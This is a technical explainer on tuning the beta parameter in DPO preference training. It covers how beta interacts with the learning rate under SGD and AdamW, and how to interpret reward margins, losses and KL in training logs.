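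A large language model can be restricted in this sense and still fit every label in its training set, because the dataset covers only a tiny share of the possible answers. The margins on the training pairs can grow without limit while the model generalizes wrongly to answers that nobody compared. Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds auxiliary variables to the loss to make up for the missing flexibility. They report that it matched held-out human preferences better than DPO in tests on language models. This fits their diagnosis, but it does not measure how much of DPO's error in a large model comes from the restriction.

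## Setting the learning rate together with beta

The optimum of the loss is where training would end if it ran indefinitely. Real runs stop after a few hundred or a few thousand steps, and under some optimizers beta changes the size of each step. Lowering beta without changing any other setting can therefore produce a policy closer to the reference model, even though it moves the optimum further from that model.

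### Two factors in the gradient

Writing the loss on one pair as log(1 + e^(−βΔ)) and differentiating with respect to the log-ratio margin gives

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\Delta} = -\beta\,\frac{e^{-\beta\Delta}}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

The β in front scales the whole gradient, while the β inside the sigmoid determines how large Δ must become before the pair contributes little. The factor σ(−βΔ) is the probability, under the policy's implicit reward model, that the annotator would prefer the rejected response. It starts at 0.5 and falls to about 0.05 when the reward margin βΔ reaches 3, which requires a Δ of 300 nats at β = 0.01 but 6 nats at β = 0.5.

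The size of the gradient, βσ(−βΔ), depends on both factors:

| β | At Δ = 0 | At Δ = 2 | At Δ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.0045 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.012 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.00002 |

At the start of training, the gradient is proportional to β. Once the margin Δ has reached 20 nats, the gradient is larger at β = 0.1 than at 0.01 or 0.5, because at 0.01 the factor of β in front of the sigmoid is small and at 0.5 the sigmoid factor is close to zero. For a fixed positive margin, the gradient is largest when βΔ is about 1.28, so increasing β strengthens the update only for pairs below that value.

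The optimizer changes the model's parameters θ, not Δ directly. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the parameters is −βσ(−βΔ) times the gradient of Δ. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest optimizer, subtracts this gradient multiplied by the learning rate η. If g is the length of the gradient of Δ with respect to the parameters, one SGD step on a single pair changes the margin by approximately

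$$\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,g^2$$

At the first step, where the sigmoid is one half, the update depends on the learning rate η and β only through their product. A run with β = 0.1 and η = 0.0001 takes the same first step as a run with β = 0.05 and η = 0.0002. In a batch of several pairs, each pair also changes the margins of the others, by an amount that depends on how well their gradients align. The formula for one pair is then only an approximation, but the β in front of the gradient still multiplies the whole step.

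Kruzhilov used training logs to check whether the gradient is proportional to beta. The average absolute gradient per parameter at the first logged step was 0.0000041 at β = 0.0005, 0.0000084 at β = 0.001 and 0.000016 at β = 0.002. The gradients divided by beta agreed to within about 2% from β = 0.0005 to β = 0.01. This result follows from calculus when the policy still equals the reference model, so the check confirms that the code behaves as expected but is little evidence about the rest of training.

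### Where training stalls

To predict how far a run gets, Kruzhilov assumes that a pair stops moving once its gradient βσ(−βΔ) falls to some tolerance τ. The tolerance stands for several things at once: noise between batches, the decay of the learning rate and the limited number of steps. Setting βσ(−βΔ) = τ gives 1 + e^(βΔ) = β/τ, and therefore

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau}-1\right)$$

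This has a positive solution only when β is greater than 2τ. The gradient is largest at the start, where it equals β/2, so a run with β at or below 2τ starts with a gradient no larger than the tolerance and never moves. Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone. As β increases beyond 2τ, the margin at which training stalls rises quickly, peaks and then declines roughly as ln(β/τ)/β.

To find the peak margin, set the derivative with respect to β to zero. With v = β/τ − 1, this gives ln v = 1 + 1/v, so v ≈ 3.59. The margin therefore peaks at β ≈ 4.6τ, where it equals 1/(τv), or about 0.28/τ. For τ = 0.0006, the dead zone ends at β = 0.0012 and the highest possible margin is 464 nats, at β ≈ 0.0028.

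Kruzhilov compared this curve with the HelpSteer3 runs, which trained Qwen3-4B on 36,299 pairs at 14 values of beta. The runs used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, here totaling 33 million parameters. The optimizer was SGD with a maximum learning rate of 0.0002, and each run lasted six epochs, or 9,078 steps of 24 pairs. To estimate the realized KL, Kruzhilov sampled eight answers to each of 256 held-out prompts and averaged the log-ratios. The table lists the KL per token and the model's predicted margin for τ = 0.0006.

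| β | Predicted Δ (nats) | Realized KL (nats per token) | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0 | 0.04 | 4 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.35 | 4 |
| 0.0015 | 270 | 0.61 | 3 |
| 0.002 | 424 | 0.83 | 4 |
| 0.0025 | 461 | 1.00 | 5 |
| 0.003 | 462 | 0.99 | 4 |
| 0.005 | 398 | 0.84 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 275 | 0.54 | 4 |
| 0.02 | 174 | 0.29 | 2 |
| 0.04 | 105 | 0.13 | 2 |
| 0.075 | 64 | 0.07 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 29 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 21 | 0.01 | 1 |

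A KL of 1.00 per token is a very large change. It adds up to an average of 300 nats over a 300-token answer, compared with 3 nats at β = 0.3. The KL falls steadily as beta rises above 0.003, which is consistent with the usual description of beta. Below 0.0025 the relation reverses, and the run with the smallest beta stays close to the reference model. The KL is almost the same at β = 0.002 and β = 0.005, so one can't tell from the KL alone which of the two values a run used.

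The stopping model gets the general shape right, but it did not predict the location of the peak, because Kruzhilov calculated τ by dividing the peak's location in this sweep, between 0.0025 and 0.003, by 4.6. Fitting the whole curve to the average held-out margins gave a similar τ of 0.00064, but those margins came from the same runs. The model also describes the margin of a single pair rather than KL, and Kruzhilov proposes no general formula relating that margin to KL.

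The predicted dead zone is also too sharp. At β = 0.001, which lies inside it, the KL reached 0.35 per token, about a third of the maximum. Kruzhilov attributes movement in the dead zone to random variation between batches and other finite-sample effects, but the limited number of steps probably matters more.

The single-pair step formula shows why. Treat g as constant and write H for the sum of the learning rates over all steps, about 0.91 in these runs. Adding up the steps without any tolerance gives

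$$\beta\Delta + e^{\beta\Delta} - 1 = \beta^2 g^2 H$$

Kruzhilov estimates g at about 250 from the initial gradients of whole batches. With that value, a run at the peak would need about nine times as many steps to reach the margin at which the stopping model predicts a stall. Even if g were 370 throughout, roughly its level by the end of the first epoch, the run would need four times as many. So the runs with small betas appear to have ended while their margins were still growing.

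For small beta, the equation reduces to Δ ≈ βg²H/2, which is about 14 nats at β = 0.0005 and 28 nats at β = 0.001. The average held-out margins in the two sets of runs were 16 and 28. The close match may be partly luck, since the estimate of g comes from batches and ignores differences between pairs. The equation also has a peak, where βΔ = 2, but it falls at β ≈ 0.012 for g = 250 and 0.008 for g = 370, which is three to four times too high. Still, in both calculations, with a fixed learning rate and a fixed number of SGD steps, the policy moves little at very small and very large betas and furthest in between.

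The position of the peak depends on the rest of the training setup, so 0.0025 is not a general threshold. In the stopping model, τ is inversely proportional to the learning rate, so doubling the learning rate halves both τ and the beta at the peak. A very low learning rate moves the peak to a higher beta. At 0.0000002, a thousand times lower than in these runs, the equation for a limited number of steps would put the peak near β = 0.4. If someone switched to SGD but kept a learning rate typical of AdamW, even common values of beta such as 0.1 could therefore be on the rising side, where lowering beta makes the policy move less.

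### Why AdamW mostly cancels the front factor

Most developers train language models with AdamW, a version of the Adam optimizer that handles weight decay separately. Adam keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient, m, and of its square, v. Apart from weight decay and a correction for the first few steps, it changes the parameter by

$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If every gradient doubles, m doubles and so does √v, and their ratio stays the same. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) states the general result that Adam cancels any constant multiplying the whole loss. In DPO, the front factor β is such a constant.

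The cancellation is not exact, because ε does not grow with the gradient. Write each gradient as βh, where h contains everything except the front factor, and let v_h be the running average of h². Kruzhilov shows that the denominator then becomes √v_h + ε/β, while the numerator no longer contains the front factor. The two terms in the denominator are equal at

$$\beta_{\mathrm{crit}} = \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{v_h}}$$

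At this threshold, β_crit, the steps are half the size they would be without ε. In general, they are β/(β + β_crit) times that size, so they reach 90% of it when beta is nine times the threshold. Far below the threshold, the steps become proportional to beta, as under SGD.

To estimate the threshold, Kruzhilov took the overall gradient length from training logs, divided it by beta and spread it evenly over the trainable parameters. The table gives the results for two LoRA runs with ε = 10⁻⁸, PyTorch's default. One trained Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences from AI judges. The other trained Mamba-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter language model, on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers.

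| Run | Stage | β for half-size steps | β for 90% of full size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, UltraFeedback | First epoch | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Qwen3-4B, UltraFeedback | Last epoch | 4.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Mamba-2, HH-RLHF | First epoch | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Mamba-2, HH-RLHF | Last epoch | 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ |

The threshold is highest at the start because h is smallest there. Even then, at β = 0.01 the constant ε shortens the steps by about 0.1% for Mamba-2 and by less than 0.01% for Qwen3-4B. The front factor therefore has almost no effect on AdamW's step size between β = 0.01 and β = 0.2.

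At extremely small betas the steps do shrink. Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback with AdamW for six epochs, using five seeds for each beta. The KL stayed near zero at β = 10⁻⁸, 7 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ but clearly rose at β = 0.001. The threshold formula explains the result at 10⁻⁸, where the first steps should be about 1.5% of full size. It does not fully explain the result at 10⁻⁶, where the first steps should be about 60% of full size and later steps should grow as the threshold falls.

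The threshold estimates may be too low for most parameters because the formula uses a root-mean-square gradient, which a few large values can dominate. In the UltraFeedback runs, the root-mean-square value was about four times the average absolute gradient, so many parameters must have had much smaller gradients and higher thresholds. Even if the estimates were a hundred times too low, β = 0.1 would still be well above the threshold in both models.

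A larger ε could change that conclusion, since the threshold is proportional to it. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the estimated beta at which steps reach 90% of full size at the start of the Mamba-2 run rises to about 0.01, the lower end of the usual range. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) found the same problem in ordinary pretraining, where AdamW's updates became small when the root-mean-square gradient fell to the level of ε. Reducing ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss of a 4.8-billion-parameter model. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024) proposes replacing the division in Adam with an arctangent function, which removes ε. Either change would also prevent DPO's steps from shrinking at an extremely small beta.

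Gradient clipping is another exception to the cancellation. Many training setups shorten any gradient whose length exceeds a limit, often 1.0, before passing it to the optimizer. A larger beta pushes more batches' gradients over the limit, and clipping reduces the influence of those batches relative to the rest. Adam cannot undo this because clipping divides the gradients of different batches by different amounts.

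The β inside the sigmoid still matters under AdamW. With the same learning rate, runs at β = 0.01 and β = 0.2 take nearly identical first steps, but at β = 0.2 each pair loses its influence at a margin 20 times smaller. Adam cannot cancel this difference because the sigmoid factor differs between pairs at each step.

*Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* illustrates the limitation with a model trained using Adam on three data sources whose losses had different scales. The model reached the target error in about 10 steps on the source with the largest scale and about 105 steps on the source with the smallest. When the scales were equal, it needed about 10 steps on all three. For the same reason, giving each preference pair its own beta still changes the relative influence of the pairs under AdamW.

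At ordinary values of beta and a fixed learning rate, a larger beta should therefore leave an AdamW-trained policy closer to the reference model. *Scaffold-Conditioned Preference Triplets for Controllable Molecular Optimization with Large Language Models* (2026) reports this pattern for a model that edits molecules to improve their properties. At a fixed learning rate, a larger beta led to smaller edits and slightly more similarity to the original molecule. A higher learning rate had the opposite effect. The same pattern would appear under SGD on the declining side of the peak, so this result does not test the cancellation.

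*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) tuned the learning rate at β = 0.2 for paraphrase detection, then tuned beta at the best learning rate and again found 0.2 to be best. It describes the effect differently, suggesting that larger betas did slightly worse because they can cause overly aggressive updates. That could happen under SGD early in training, but AdamW would remove the front factor on which this explanation depends. The score differences were modest, and tuning one setting at a time can miss a better combination of the two.

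### A rule for each optimizer

With SGD, keep the product of the learning rate and beta constant:

$$\eta_{\text{new}} = \eta_{\text{old}}\,\frac{\beta_{\text{old}}}{\beta_{\text{new}}}$$

If a learning rate of 0.0001 works at β = 0.1, suitable starting values are 0.001 at β = 0.01 and 0.00002 at β = 0.5, which give the first step the same size in all three runs. In the stopping model, this rescaling also removes the dead zone and the peak. The stalling margin becomes (1/β) ln(β_old/τ − 1), where τ is the tolerance at the old setting, and it always falls as beta rises. The product βΔ stays constant, as it does at the optimum when the label frequencies are known. Dividing the loss by beta has the same effect on SGD as this rescaling.

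The rule preserves the size of the first step but not the final distance from the reference model. With a smaller beta, pairs still contribute noticeably to the gradient at larger margins, so the policy should move further once the learning rate is rescaled. In all five of Kruzhilov's comparisons with rescaled learning rates, the run with the smaller beta ended with the higher KL.

Gradient clipping can break the rule, because the length of a step no longer depends on beta once the gradient is clipped. Raising the learning rate by a factor of ten then makes the step ten times longer. In the HelpSteer3 runs, the initial gradient had a length of about 125β, so a clipping limit of 1.0 would shorten it even at β = 0.01. Multiplying the limit by β_new/β_old or turning clipping off preserves the rule.

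Few developers train language models with SGD, but that may change because it needs less memory. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) found that SGD matched or outperformed AdamW in reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and used up to 15.7 GB less memory. Its experiments did not cover DPO, whose gradients may behave differently.

With AdamW, the existing learning rate is the right starting point for tuning when beta changes within the usual range. The SGD rule would be a mistake. If beta were lowered from 0.1 to 0.01, the rule would raise the learning rate tenfold and make the steps ten times larger, because AdamW has already cancelled the front factor. If beta is below about 0.0001 or ε is unusually large, it is safer to estimate the threshold from the gradient logs before assuming that the cancellation holds.

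Both rules follow from the optimizers' update formulas and should apply to models of any size. The numerical estimates of the SGD peak and the AdamW thresholds are less general because they come from a single preprint's experiments on models of about 3 to 4 billion parameters, all trained with LoRA. Full fine-tuning changes the number of trainable parameters and the size of their gradients, so the peak and the thresholds could differ.

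Tuning is still necessary under AdamW because equal first steps do not make the same learning rate best at every beta. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained Qwen3 models of five sizes with AdamW on every combination of three learning rates and three betas. They used two preference datasets, Dolci-Instruct-DPO and UltraFeedback, and averaged the standardized scores from eleven benchmarks. The best combinations were:

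| Model size | Dolci: learning rate, β | UltraFeedback: learning rate, β |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 |
| 1.7B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 |
| 4B | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 |
| 8B | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 |
| 14B | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 |

On Dolci, the best learning rate fell by a factor of four between the smallest and largest models, while the best beta stayed at 0.01. On UltraFeedback, the four larger models did best with the highest learning rate and the highest beta. For the 8B and 14B models, the best of the nine combinations on each dataset was the worst on the other. Training took about 2,031 steps on Dolci and 469 on UltraFeedback, which may explain part of the difference in learning rate.

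Mahadik and colleagues ran each combination with only one seed, and many of the best combinations were at the edge of the grid, so better values may lie outside it. The results show that a good pair of settings can fail on another dataset, but they do not test AdamW's cancellation directly, because they compare benchmark scores rather than step sizes or KL. Mahadik and colleagues recommend searching over the learning rate and beta together for each new model and dataset, and extending the grid whenever the best value is at its edge. The old learning rate is a reasonable centre for that search.

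## Reading rewards, margins and losses in training logs

The rewards, reward margin and loss are the most prominent numbers in DPO training logs, and all three depend on beta. In a search over learning rates and betas, runs with different betas can therefore log different margins for policies that moved equally far from the reference model, or the same loss for policies that moved very different distances.

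### Which logged numbers contain beta

The table lists the quantities defined in Hugging Face's current manual for TRL's DPO trainer. The last column gives the effect of doubling beta with the policy unchanged.

| Logged name | Meaning | Effect of doubling β |
|---|---|---|
| `rewards/chosen`, `rewards/rejected` | β times the answer's log-ratio, averaged over pairs | Doubles |
| `rewards/margins` | βΔ, averaged over pairs | Doubles |
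| `rewards/accuracies` | Share of pairs with Δ above zero | None |
| `loss` | −log σ(βΔ), averaged over pairs | Rises or falls, depending on the margins |
| `logps/chosen`, `logps/rejected` | Log-probability under the policy | None |
| `grad_norm` | Length of the gradient before clipping | Doubles at the first step, no fixed rule later |
| `entropy`, `mean_token_accuracy`, `logits/chosen`, `logits/rejected` | Properties of the policy's token predictions | None |

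The table covers only the arithmetic, but beta also affects which policy training produces, so even accuracy usually differs between runs with different betas. The loss entry assumes TRL's default loss. If a developer combines several losses, `loss` no longer depends on βΔ alone. The DPO code in torchtune, a PyTorch fine-tuning library, is based on TRL's and also multiplies the rewards by beta.

Reward accuracy is easy to misread because it compares implicit rewards, not probabilities. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −6 and the rejected one −2, and training moves them to −5 and −3. Δ is then 2 nats, so the pair counts as correct, but the policy is still about seven times as likely to produce the rejected answer as the preferred one. The 42% that Chen and colleagues measured for Zephyr 7B is not comparable with `rewards/accuracies` because it is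 the share of pairs the model ranked correctly by probability. At the first step every reward is zero, and TRL counts a pair as correct only if the preferred answer's reward is strictly higher, so an accuracy near zero at that point does not indicate a problem.

The log-probabilities are not multiplied by beta. Hugging Face defines `logps/chosen` as the average log-probability assigned to the tokens of the preferred answer, which could mean a sum over each answer, averaged over the batch, or an average per token. The size of the number usually shows which is meant. For answers of a few hundred tokens, a value of −300 must be a sum, and a value of −1 is almost certainly a per-token average. TRL cuts sequences at 1,024 tokens by default, so the log-probabilities of longer examples cover only the tokens that are kept.

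Neither the margin nor the accuracy shows whether the preferred answer has become more likely, because both answers can lose probability while the margin grows. Im, Danieli and colleagues, in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Learning*, link the fall in the preferred answers' probability partly to a mismatch between the partition functions of the trained and optimal models. A negative `rewards/chosen` means that the preferred answers are, on average, less likely than under the reference model. Beta scales this value without changing its sign, so the average drop in log-probability, in nats, is the value's magnitude divided by beta.

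Trainers also summarize gradients differently in their logs. TRL logs the Euclidean length of the gradient, whereas Kruzhilov's code logged the average absolute value per parameter. For the 33 million trainable parameters in the HelpSteer3 runs, the Euclidean length is at least 16,000 times the average absolute value.

### From reward margins to nats

To recover the log-ratio margin, divide the logged reward margin by the beta of the run:

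$$\Delta = \frac{\text{logged margin}}{\beta}$$

Dividing a logged reward by beta gives the log-ratio. This also works for average rewards, because beta is the same for every pair in an ordinary run.

Kruzhilov's HelpSteer3 sweep shows how much the conversion matters. The table gives the margins on held-out pairs and the realized KL at four of the sweep's fourteen betas.

| β | Reward margin, mean βΔ | Mean Δ (nats) | Median Δ (nats) | 95th percentile of Δ (nats) | KL (nats per token) |
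|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.38 | 152 | 87 | 708 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.75 | 75 | 49 | 321 | 0.54 |
| 0.04 | 1.2 | 29 | 24 | 106 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 12 | 12 | 32 | 0.01 |

From the top row to the bottom, the reward margin rises almost tenfold while the log-ratio margin falls by a factor of twelve. Someone who ranked these runs by `rewards/margins` would conclude that the last one had learned the preferences most strongly, although its policy had barely moved. Two other runs in the sweep had nearly equal final log-ratio margins, 16 nats at β = 0.0005 and 15 nats at β = 0.2, but their reward margins were 0.008 and 3.0, which differ by a factor of more than 350.

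In an older manual, Hugging Face treated a rising reward margin as a sign of improvement. This is reasonable within a single run, where beta is constant and the margin can rise only if Δ does. It doesn't work for comparing runs with different betas, because a larger beta can raise the margin even when Δ is unchanged.

The reward margin, βΔ, is still the right measure of how much a pair can contribute to further training, because the sigmoid factor in the gradient depends on it. A pair with the mean margin at β = 0.0025 retains 81% of its initial sigmoid factor, compared with 5% at β = 0.3. Δ in nats is the better measure of how far the policy has moved on the dataset's answers.

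The mean margin can hide a wide spread. At β = 0.0025 it is 1.7 times the median, and one pair in twenty has a margin above 700 nats, so a few pairs account for much of the mean. At β = 0.3 the mean and median are nearly equal. Logging the median as well takes little effort and shows the difference.

Rewards are hard to interpret when beta is unknown. In the Hugging Face forum thread *DPO*, a user asks why the preferred reward has risen to 15 and the rejected one has fallen to −35, and what this means. A reply explains that the rewards are scaled differences of log-probabilities and that their size reflects how strongly the model favours or disfavours an answer. The user does not give beta, which sets the scale. At TRL's default of 0.1, the log-ratios are 150 and −350 nats, a drastic change for answers of a few hundred tokens. At β = 0.5 they are 30 and −70. The reward margin is 50 in both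 cases, so the modelled preference probability is σ(50), which is about 2 × 10⁻²² below 1.

The conversion also assumes that the trainer multiplied by beta exactly once. A sample log in Thinking Machines' *dpo guide* lists a preferred reward of 0.053621, a rejected reward of 0.032152 and a margin of 0.002147. The guide defines the margin as the average difference between the two rewards, but that difference is 0.021469, ten times the logged value. Thinking Machines recommends 0.1 as a starting beta, so the most likely explanation is that the code multiplied the margin by beta a second time.

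The loss in the same log shows which value entered the sigmoid. Because −log σ is convex, the average loss over a set of pairs is at least the loss at their average margin. A mean reward margin of 0.002147 would therefore mean a loss of at least 0.692, but the logged loss is 0.684. That loss requires a mean margin of at least 0.0187, and the difference between the two logged rewards, 0.0215, is large enough. With β = 0.1, the log-ratio margin is 0.0215/0.1, or about 0.21 nats. Dividing the logged margin by β would give a value ten times too small. Comparing the logged margin with the difference between the two logged rewards catches this kind of error.

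A log-ratio depends on which reference model the trainer used. TRL's `sync_ref_model` option blends the current policy into the reference model periodically, every 512 steps by default. With this option on, Δ measures the distance from the latest reference model, so it can shrink when the reference model is updated even though the policy has not moved back towards its starting point.

### Equal losses from different policies

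The DPO loss depends on β and Δ only through their product, the reward margin, so Δ = 100 nats at β = 0.01 and Δ = 50 nats at β = 0.02 both give a loss of 0.313. Every run also starts at a loss of log 2, or 0.693, whatever its β. A loss curve therefore tracks the reward margin and doesn't separately show how far the policy has moved.

At small betas, the loss curve can look flat while the policy changes a great deal. In the HelpSteer3 runs at β = 0.001, the mean held-out margin was 28 nats, or 0.028 after multiplying by beta. By the convexity bound, the loss could have fallen by at most 0.014 from its starting value, yet the KL had reached 0.35 nats per token.

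Different policies can also have matching losses. Kruzhilov showed this by training Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback twice, once with β = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001, and once with β = 0.02 and a learning rate of 0.0005. The optimizer was SGD, so the first steps were the same size. The table shows averages over four seeds on held-out data.

| Epoch | Loss, β = 0.01 | Loss, β = 0.02 | KL per token, β = 0.01 | KL per token, β = 0.02 |
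|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.573 | 0.566 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.554 | 0.552 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.526 | 0.531 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.521 | 0.522 | 0.81 | 0.28 |

From the first epoch on, the losses at β = 0.01 and β = 0.02 stayed within about 0.005 of each other, but the KL was 2.9 to 4.1 times as high at β = 0.01. The final losses imply mean log-ratio margins of at least 38 nats at β = 0.01 and 19 nats at β = 0.02.

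The policies also performed differently. On AlpacaEval 2, a judge model (here Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct) compares a policy's answers with reference answers from GPT-4 Turbo. The policy trained at β = 0.01 won 41.5% of the comparisons and the one trained at β = 0.02 won 61.4%. After a standard correction for answer length, the win rates were 48.6% and 62.4%. On IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, the policies fully followed 78.2% and 79.8% of prompts under strict scoring. In this experiment, the β = 0.02 policy stayed closer to the reference model and did better on both benchmarks, but the loss curves could not have been used to identify it as the better policy.

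Kruzhilov explains the overlap by how fast each run's gradient fades. At first Δ grows equally fast in both runs, so βΔ grows faster at the larger beta and that run's loss falls sooner. The values at half an epoch fit this account. The larger-beta run then slows down first because its sigmoid factor shrinks sooner, and the other run catches up in βΔ with about twice the Δ. This is also consistent with the optimum for fixed label frequencies, where βΔ is the same at every beta. The closer the runs come to that optimum, the less their losses reflect the difference between their policies.

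Kruzhilov repeated the comparison on other data and models, again with SGD and a constant product of beta and the learning rate, but with one seed per setting. The table gives the losses and KL values from the sixth epoch, with the smaller beta first, and the largest loss gap across all six epochs.

| Dataset and model | β | Held-out loss | Largest loss gap | KL per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, Qwen3-4B | 0.05 and 0.1 | 0.583 and 0.585 | 0.003 | 0.085 and 0.008 |
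| UltraFeedback, Ministral-3B | 0.01 and 0.03 | 0.662 and 0.659 | 0.008 | 0.72 and 0.12 |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.005 and 0.015 | 0.661 and 0.659 | 0.030 | 4.06 and 1.33 |

On HelpSteer3 the KL differed by a factor of about ten. That ratio is less certain than the others because the model trained at β = 0.1 stayed very close to the reference model. Its KL estimate after one epoch was slightly negative. A true KL divergence can't be negative, so this reflects sampling noise.

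The loss curves of the HH-RLHF runs did not overlap. After one epoch the held-out losses were 0.642 at β = 0.005 and 0.671 at β = 0.015, and the training losses ended at 0.53 and 0.62. Kruzhilov attributes this to noisy data, the threefold difference in beta, very large policy changes and an initial gap that six epochs did not fully close. The last explanation does not fit the mechanism, under which the larger-beta run should have the lower loss at first, because here the smaller-beta run did. The smaller-beta run's held-out loss then rose from 0.634 in the second epoch to 0.661 in the sixth, while its KL climbed from 2.7 to 4.1 nats per token. The final held-out losses are therefore close because that run got worse. A developer who looked only at the last checkpoint would see nearly equal held-out losses from policies with a threefold difference in KL.

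All these runs used SGD with rescaled learning rates. Similar overlaps are plausible in an AdamW sweep at a single learning rate, where the first steps are also about equal in size, but these experiments did not test that case.

### Comparing runs at a common beta

To make losses comparable, evaluate every run at the same beta, whatever beta it trained with. For each held-out pair, calculate Δ from the four log-probabilities and then average

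$$-\log\sigma(\beta_{\text{eval}}\,\Delta)$$

with one value of β_eval for all runs. This needs no retraining, but it does need the margin of each pair, because the average loss cannot be calculated from the average margin.

This evaluation fails if a developer loads a trained checkpoint into TRL's DPO trainer without specifying a reference model, because the trainer defaults to using the checkpoint itself as the reference. Every Δ is then zero and the loss is 0.693 for every run. The developer has to supply the original reference model explicitly.

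β_eval affects more than the scale of the result. For example, suppose two policies each rank nine of ten pairs correctly. Policy A has a margin of 20 nats on each of the nine correct pairs and −60 nats on the tenth, while policy B has margins of 5 and −5 nats.

| β_eval | Loss of policy A | Loss of policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.642 | 0.673 |
| 0.1 | 0.714 | 0.524 |
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 0.329 |

Policy A has a lower loss than Policy B at a β_eval of 0.01 and a higher loss at 0.1. When β_eval is very small, the loss is approximately log 2 − β_eval Δ/2, so the policy with the larger mean margin has the lower loss. The mean margin is 12 nats for A and 4 for B. When β_eval is large, correctly ranked pairs add almost nothing to the loss, and each wrongly ranked pair adds about β_eval times the size of its error. At 0.1, Policy A's loss is higher than the 0.693 that a coin flip would give, although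 its accuracy is 90%.

A sensible way to compare runs in a beta sweep is to compute each run's loss at one fixed beta, such as 0.1, as the main measure, then repeat the calculation at the smallest and largest betas in the sweep. If the ranking of the runs changes, the loss alone is not enough to determine which run predicts preferences better.

Kruzhilov also evaluates runs at a common beta, but sets it to 1 and leaves out the reference model, so the sigmoid's input is the policy's log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. In the HelpSteer3 sweep this loss ranged from 9.9 to 13.9, far above the 0.693 it would be if the policy gave both answers equal probability. Whole-answer log-probabilities often differ by tens of nats. At β = 1, a pair that the policy ranks wrongly by 50 nats adds about 50 to the summed loss, so the result mainly reflects the size of the ranking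 errors.

Computing the standard DPO loss at a common beta of 1 gives values on an odd scale, but it corrected a misleading comparison between AdamW runs that Kruzhilov trained on HelpSteer3 with a rescaled DPO loss. When the standard loss was computed with each run's own beta, the run at β = 0.015 had the lowest loss, even though it had learned least aggressively. At the common beta, it had the highest loss.

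The loss at a common beta measures how well the policy predicts held-out preferences when used as a reward model, so a lower loss does not necessarily mean a better policy. In the HelpSteer3 sweep, the lowest common-beta losses occurred at β = 0.0025 and 0.003, where the KL was highest, and the UltraFeedback experiment shows that a large KL can go with a much lower win rate. Choosing beta from a sweep therefore requires both the common-beta loss and an evaluation of answers that the policy generates.

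### Dividing by answer length

A length-normalized version of DPO divides each answer's log-ratio by its number of tokens |y| before taking the difference:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\frac{\ell_w}{|y_w|}-\frac{\ell_l}{|y_l|}\right]\right)$$

Here $\ell_w$ and $\ell_l$ are again the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected answers.

*Add length-normalized sigmoid loss type to DPO trainer* (BrownianNotion, 2026) proposed this addition to TRL and identified the loss as the one used for the open models Tülu 3 and OLMo. TRL's manual now lists it as `sigmoid_norm`, which is meant to reduce the standard loss's answer-length bias.

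Beta now multiplies nats per token instead of nats per answer, so its numerical value has a different meaning. If both answers have L tokens, the sigmoid's input is βΔ/L, and the two losses are equal when

$$\beta_{\text{standard}} = \frac{\beta_{\text{normalized}}}{L}$$

For two 300-token answers, β = 5 in the normalized loss corresponds to a standard beta of 5/300, or about 0.017, which is below the common default of 0.1. The equivalent is 0.05 for 100-token answers and 0.005 for 1,000-token answers. Matching a standard beta of 0.1 on 300-token answers would take a normalized beta of 30.

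Changing the loss type without changing beta therefore alters the training setup substantially. TRL's default beta of 0.1 applies to both losses, but under `sigmoid_norm` with 300-token answers, it is equivalent to a standard beta of about 0.0003. Even a log-ratio margin of 100 nats would then reduce the loss only from 0.693 to 0.677, so the loss would look almost flat. With SGD, the gradient would also be 300 times smaller than in standard DPO at the same beta.

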